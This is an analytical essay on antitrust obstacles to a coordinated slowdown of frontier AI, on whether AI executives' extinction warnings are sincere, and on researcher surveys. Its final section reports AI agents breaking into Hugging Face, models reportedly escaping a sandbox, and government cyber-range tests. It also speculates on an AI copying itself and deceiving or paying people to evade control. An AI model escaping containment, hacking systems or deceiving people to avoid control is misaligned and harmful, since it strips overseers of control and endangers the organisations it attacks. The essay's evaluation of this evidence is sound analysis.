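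Those companies were by then also being sued for the opposite reason. On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the non-profits want a judge to use California's unfair competition law to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that they quote the executives' own warnings as evidence. If the non-profits won, the companies would have to slow down without any agreement among themselves.

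### Do the companies need an exemption?

American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A shared safety test could do well under this rule because it might help customers compare models. An agreement to make all models improve more slowly is much harder to defend.

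The companies could not defend an agreed slowdown against an antitrust charge simply by arguing that slower is safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that only Congress could make an exception to antitrust law on those grounds.

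The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports their answers without attributing them to individuals. The most common view was that companies need no exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert pointed to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials start trading competition for safety, they will soon be asked to trade it for other fashionable goals. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinate without clear limits.

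The guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter is quick and easy to withdraw, but it doesn't stop customers from suing. A company worried about cases like *Buist* would therefore still prefer an exemption from Congress, even if it trusted the Justice Department.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". But they don't oppose safety talks between the companies, and they propose a structure for them until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

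### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, is less concerned with the legal details than with who is in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the AI race. A slowdown would tend to preserve its lead.

Karpf is especially critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the officials who work inside banks, but those officials are there because the government requires it. Karpf thinks evaluators without that requirement would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, would be doing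 similar work at the next desk and would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. The evaluators would hardly be independent if Anthropic's investors paid them properly.

His argument about money is convincing. A government could address the problem by charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. But legal powers don't guarantee good supervision. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, found that Fed supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

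Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, agrees with Karpf about self-regulation. According to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she called it a "proven failure" at big technology companies and urged Congress to help regulate AI. Amodei has moved towards this view. Stanton reports that his November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

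The best reply to Karpf and Khan is that a law might arrive too late. Trump had rejected regulation, and federal legislation had largely stalled. If Amodei was right in September that a catastrophic swarm might be 6 to 12 months away, an imperfect agreement could be better than none. This reply depends on his forecast, which is harder for outsiders to check than for the companies that want the agreement.

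The claim that no company can slow down alone also needs qualifying. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. In the November essay, Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that other companies copy good practices once recruits start choosing Anthropic because of them. If this "Race to the Top" works as well as he says, companies can do a good deal without an agreement. But it works less well for slowing research, because a company that copies a slowdown may lose its customers, a much larger loss than it would take by copying a safety test.

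### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

A sincere company and a greedy one might sign the same agreement, so its terms are better evidence than its members' motives. The table lists the features that matter most.

| | Safety agreement | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies limit | A specific danger, such as releasing a model before it passes a test | Budgets, release dates or improvement in general |
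| When the limit ends | When the model passes, or on a fixed date | When the companies decide |
| Who can change or enforce it | A public authority | The companies |
| What rivals tell each other | Incidents, attacks and safety methods | Prices, spending and product plans |
| How it treats newcomers | They can join on equal terms, and small developers are exempt | It makes entry harder |
| Where the savings go | Safety work that outsiders can check | Profits |

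In the spending example, the condition in the last row would require each of the four companies to spend the $10 billion it saved on safety research. Its profit would stay at $10 billion, so the agreement would earn it nothing. A company that refused this condition would have to explain why it needed the money. Companies might also relabel ordinary research as safety work, so evaluators would need to see their accounts.

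Evaluators would need limits too. If one group had staff inside all four companies, it would know everybody's plans, and a careless or disloyal employee could pass them from one company to another. One limit would be to let the group tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to the agreement, but not what they were building.

The US government has used safeguards like these before. In 2015 Congress protected companies that share information about cyberattacks, but still barred them from fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging plans for future competition. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave medical suppliers a defence against antitrust suits so they could coordinate during the pandemic, but officials ran the meetings and kept a full transcript.

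Amodei's September plan meets some of these conditions. He wanted outsiders to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe, which suggests a limit tied to a test. The phrase "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" is vaguer. It could mean a ban on letting AI redesign itself without supervision, or a general agreement to improve more slowly. Only the ban would be easy to defend as a safety measure.

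A law like the one he outlined in November could avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying Congress rather than agreeing on a pace among themselves. They can also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961, even when the companies hope to hurt their competitors. Critics would then have to look for favouritism in the law's text. Anthropic has not yet given them much to examine, as the bill it circulated in October left out Amodei's ideas on slowing down.

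## Do the companies mean their warnings, and does it matter?

When an executive says that his product might kill everyone, listeners have to decide whether he believes it. Many critics think he is advertising. According to this advertising hypothesis, companies talk about catastrophe because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and customers.

### Danger as a selling point

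In a passage that the blogger ayjay (2026) reposted in May, the writer Brian Phillips argued that a promise to make life a bit easier "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch", but an invention that could destroy humanity is. He added that investors needn't worry about that outcome, since their losses won't matter if the world ends.

The arithmetic behind that joke is sound. Suppose a dollar invested in an AI developer has a one in ten chance of becoming $30 and is otherwise lost, so it is worth $3 on average. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies first lowers this to $2.70. But it also lowers the value of every other investment by a tenth, so it gives investors no reason to buy supermarket shares instead.

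Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times essay of June 2026. He sees only two possibilities and considers them equally monstrous. Either the companies believe their warnings, in which case they should stop work at once and lobby to make everyone else stop, or they are frightening millions of people for money, perhaps to look powerful before selling shares or to attract engineers who already worry about AI. In *Dear AI Companies*, a summary on his website, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car makers exist.

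Ford would never warn customers that its trucks may catch fire, but the comparison misses a difference that helps Newport's case. Customers can avoid a dangerous truck by buying a different one, but cancelling an AI subscription wouldn't protect anyone if AI escaped human control, because the danger is the same for customers and everyone else. A company therefore loses few sales by warning of extinction.

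The New Republic argued in May that Amodei's January essay was "a pitch deck too". It said that calling the technology the most consequential in history is both a warning and a way to attract investors, and that Anthropic's claim to be the responsible developer also gives it a competitive advantage. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the narrower point that companies centre their pitch to investors on the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). That is easier to accept, but an executive can promise AGI without saying that it might kill anyone, so the advertising hypothesis holds only if the danger makes the promise more appealing.

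Warning that a model could be used for hacking plausibly helps sell it, because customers want the same ability to find flaws in software. Newport observes that Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview caused alarm but also strengthened the company's brand. A bank learns much less about a model's usefulness from a warning that its successors may cause human extinction.

### Warnings and share sales

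The timing looks bad for Anthropic. Seventeen days after Amodei's January essay, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic adds that in May, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic wanted to raise tens of billions more on the same day that Axios reported the company's new warning about AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic went public on 19 November, about ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to the Associated Press, it sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the share price rose 17 percent on the first day.

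Some of this would happen by chance. Suppose a company raises money four times a year and publishes five warnings on random dates. The 17 days before each fundraising cover about 19 percent of the year, so the probability that at least one warning falls within them is

1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent.

Anthropic's business also explains much of its valuation, which grew about 4.6-fold between February and the first day of trading, while its revenue grew more than sevenfold in roughly the first eight months of the year. The periods don't match exactly, but investors do not seem to have been paying a growing premium because of fears about AI.

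Neither Newport nor The New Republic cites an experiment or market study showing that warnings raise demand or valuations. Swoboda and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that there was no evidence that talk of existential risk causes investment in AI. Researchers could test this by showing corporate buyers the same product description with and without a warning and asking what they would pay. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could also run an event study, which compares a share's movement after an announcement with the movement expected from the rest of the market. If the market rises 1 percent and Anthropic usually moves 1.5 times as much, a 4 percent rise in its shares is 2.5 points more than expected. Other news could also cause such a rise, so a convincing study would need to cover many warnings.

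Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them. Anthropic had publicised the dangers of Mythos before the government restricted the company's newest models in June. Newport thinks that reports emphasising a product's dangers may be used against a company in court, and by November the non-profits suing to freeze frontier development were quoting the executives. In June, OpenAI published a cheerful plan that compared AI to electric lighting. Newport welcomed it as ordinary marketing, but it would be a strange choice if OpenAI had found that fear sells better.

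### Who worried before there was money in it

In October, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) called the advertising hypothesis, the distraction hypothesis and the charge of regulatory capture "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

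His best evidence concerns Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while Amodei worked outside the technology industry, he debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject, and others. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he hoped developers could learn to cooperate on safety. So his 2026 call for a slowdown was not an idea he came up with for the share offering. Altman also warned of the danger early, writing on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

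Alexander quotes another episode that suggests Amodei was sincere but reflects badly on OpenAI. According to The New Yorker, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed in 2017 that OpenAI help build a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers correctly, people at OpenAI could see quite different uses for the same warning.

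The outside experts include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton worked for Google for a decade until 2023, so Alexander is wrong to say that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Others who share the concern once worked for the companies. Irving (2026), who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control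 very soon.

### What surveys of researchers found

A list of famous names can't show what most researchers think. For that, Alexander relies on a 2024 survey led by Katja Grace, which her research project, AI Impacts, introduces in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a category that includes outcomes other than extinction.

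The previous edition shows how much such figures depend on method. In October 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Participants answered different versions of the extinction question. Some were asked what probability they put on future AI advances causing either of the outcomes in the phrase above. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome this bad.

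Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the way these questions are framed promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

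In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", an open question, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Even including "alignment and control", which the researchers counted separately at 4 percent, existential concern would reach only about 7 percent, the same as jobs. The concentration of power, at 3.9 percent, was only a slightly more common answer than existential risk.

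This survey has weaknesses too. Its stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the responses analysed amount to 4.3 percent of the invitations. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts compares that figure with its own survey's 15 percent. It also complains that O'Donovan and colleagues left out a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to reduce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't.

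That error could be large in either survey. If half of the 15 percent who respond see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, but only a fifth of the others do, the true share is 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 20 = 24.5 percent, about half the share in the survey results. If worried people are too busy to answer questionnaires, the results would instead understate the true share.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud. Alexander is right that concern extends well beyond the companies, but wrong, at least as of 2024, if he means that most researchers share the executives' urgency. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier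 development, though they may have had reasons other than the risk of extinction.

### Coxon and the cost of speaking

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, that counts against the advertising hypothesis, since a company that exaggerated for publicity would sound more frightened in public than in private.

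Coxon is one witness, and outsiders can't check conversations he heard at work. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Alexander says Coxon was "likely giving up millions of dollars in equity". This is a guess, and the sum depends on how many of Coxon's shares had vested, because departing employees usually keep vested shares and lose the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is clearer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later dropped the policy, but he could not have counted on that.

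The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more likely to be right. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's more than 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who gave a similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Data centres had become unpopular in the meantime, so more people were ready to listen. Lichtenberg also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible the more often people hear it.

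Many employees who stayed have also spoken publicly. In July, 1,171 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing alongside their bosses was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly they hold their views.

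### A third possibility

Newport offers two options, but a company could also believe both that AI may be catastrophic and that the danger would be greater without its involvement. He describes this position when he discusses Anthropic's June report, in which the company favoured a slowdown if one were possible but said it would have to keep going while less careful developers did. He regards this as a shrug, and says that under every reasonable ethical system, a company that believed its warnings would have to stop.

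That is too strong. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if a careful company stays out of the race and 8 percent if it joins. Someone who judges actions by their results should want it to join. If joining makes everybody hurry and raises the chance to 12 percent, it should stay out. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the company's owners stand to make a fortune if it decides that joining lowers the risk.

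In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to Scott Alexander's case against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people who think their AI company is reckless should quit and tell the world. Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin replies that people who openly want to dominate the world with AI have, in practice, the same plan, because both groups think powerful AI is dangerous, trust themselves with it, and conclude that they should accelerate.

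The two plans do differ in what the company promises to do with its lead. But outsiders can't enforce that promise, so Buterin's objection stands even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. The belief that best serves a company's interests is that it should be the one to build AI, whereas the belief that AI might kill everyone would justify closing the company.

An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still act on that belief selectively. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development. The New Republic had made a similar complaint in May, and the bill Anthropic later circulated was weaker than Amodei's own proposals.

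Recruitment also makes agreement inside a company weaker evidence that the danger is real. If one engineer in ten fears extinction and a company hires mostly from that tenth, most of its staff will share the fear, however strong or weak the evidence is. They may be honest, and some will know things that outsiders don't. But if they joined because they found the same arguments convincing, their agreement should count for less than agreement among people who were chosen without regard to their views.

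### When a motive matters

A warning can be true even if the speaker has a bad motive for giving it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit when people worry about fires, but fires are still dangerous. But the motive can make the warning weaker evidence, because the speaker might have given it even if it were false.

Imagine a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies, 100 of which are dangerous. If executives warn about 90 of the dangerous ones, but also about 540 of the 900 safe ones to get publicity, only 90 of their 630 warnings are correct. Hearing one raises the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If employees who lose money by speaking out warn about 20 of the dangerous technologies and 18 of the safe ones, their warnings are rarer, but 20 of the 38, or about 53 percent, are correct.

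If the executives would warn of danger whether or not it was real, a warning would leave the estimated chance of it at 10 percent. People who treat proof that the warning is a sales pitch as proof of safety mistakenly lower that estimate to zero. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from anyone with something to sell, such as LeCun or a chip company.

The example assumes that employees can tell dangerous technologies from safe ones. Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be badly wrong about the future. Motive therefore matters most when a claim depends on the speaker's private judgement, as with Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet, and much less when outsiders can test the claim.

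### Evidence from attacks and tests

Hacking is the danger that outsiders have tested most directly. The evidence that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July doesn't depend on OpenAI's honesty, because Hugging Face had its own records to analyse. Lichtenberg mentions that two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, before the employees signed their statement that month.

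The best controlled evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network used to test whether a model can break in. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

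The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. Still, a government institute has no model to sell, and this one also reports when models fail its tests. It said the results supported the "Critical" rating for cyber risk that OpenAI had given both models. In this case, an outsider checked a company's alarming claim about its own product and found it justified.

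Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network in earlier tests, so Anthropic had not invented the ability it was publicising when it withheld the model. Newport mentions the jaded view that withholding it was a publicity stunt, and fairly asks why Anthropic could not have added in April the safeguards it added in June.

Hacking could lead to extinction only if several other things are true. The table shows what the two pieces of evidence contribute to each.

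| Claim | Hugging Face attack, July | UK tests, December |
|---|---|---|
| AI can break into a company's network | Yes | Yes, with no defenders present |
| Developers can lose control of AI agents | Yes, at least for a time | Not tested, because breaking in was the task |
| People could not regain control | No, since Hugging Face recovered and investigated | Not tested |
| Loss of control would lead to extinction | No evidence | No evidence |

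The evidence in the top row is strong enough to justify concern about banks, hospitals and power grids. The second row rests on few cases, but one is enough to show that it can happen. The last two rows still depend on arguments about what goals more capable systems would have and whether anyone could stop them. An AI that takes over many computers might have no goal that requires harming people, or might need factories and laboratories that it can't run without human help. But it might also copy itself faster than defenders could remove it, and use its access to deceive or pay people to do what it can't.

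Further tests could narrow this gap without anyone having to trust an executive. The institute could add active defenders, which would show whether the models can keep control of a network when people try to take it back. Researchers could also give agents a harmless task and see how often they break into other systems to complete it. If a model failed against defenders, or never attacked without instructions, that would be a good reason to lower an estimate of the probability of extinction, though neither test would provide such an estimate.
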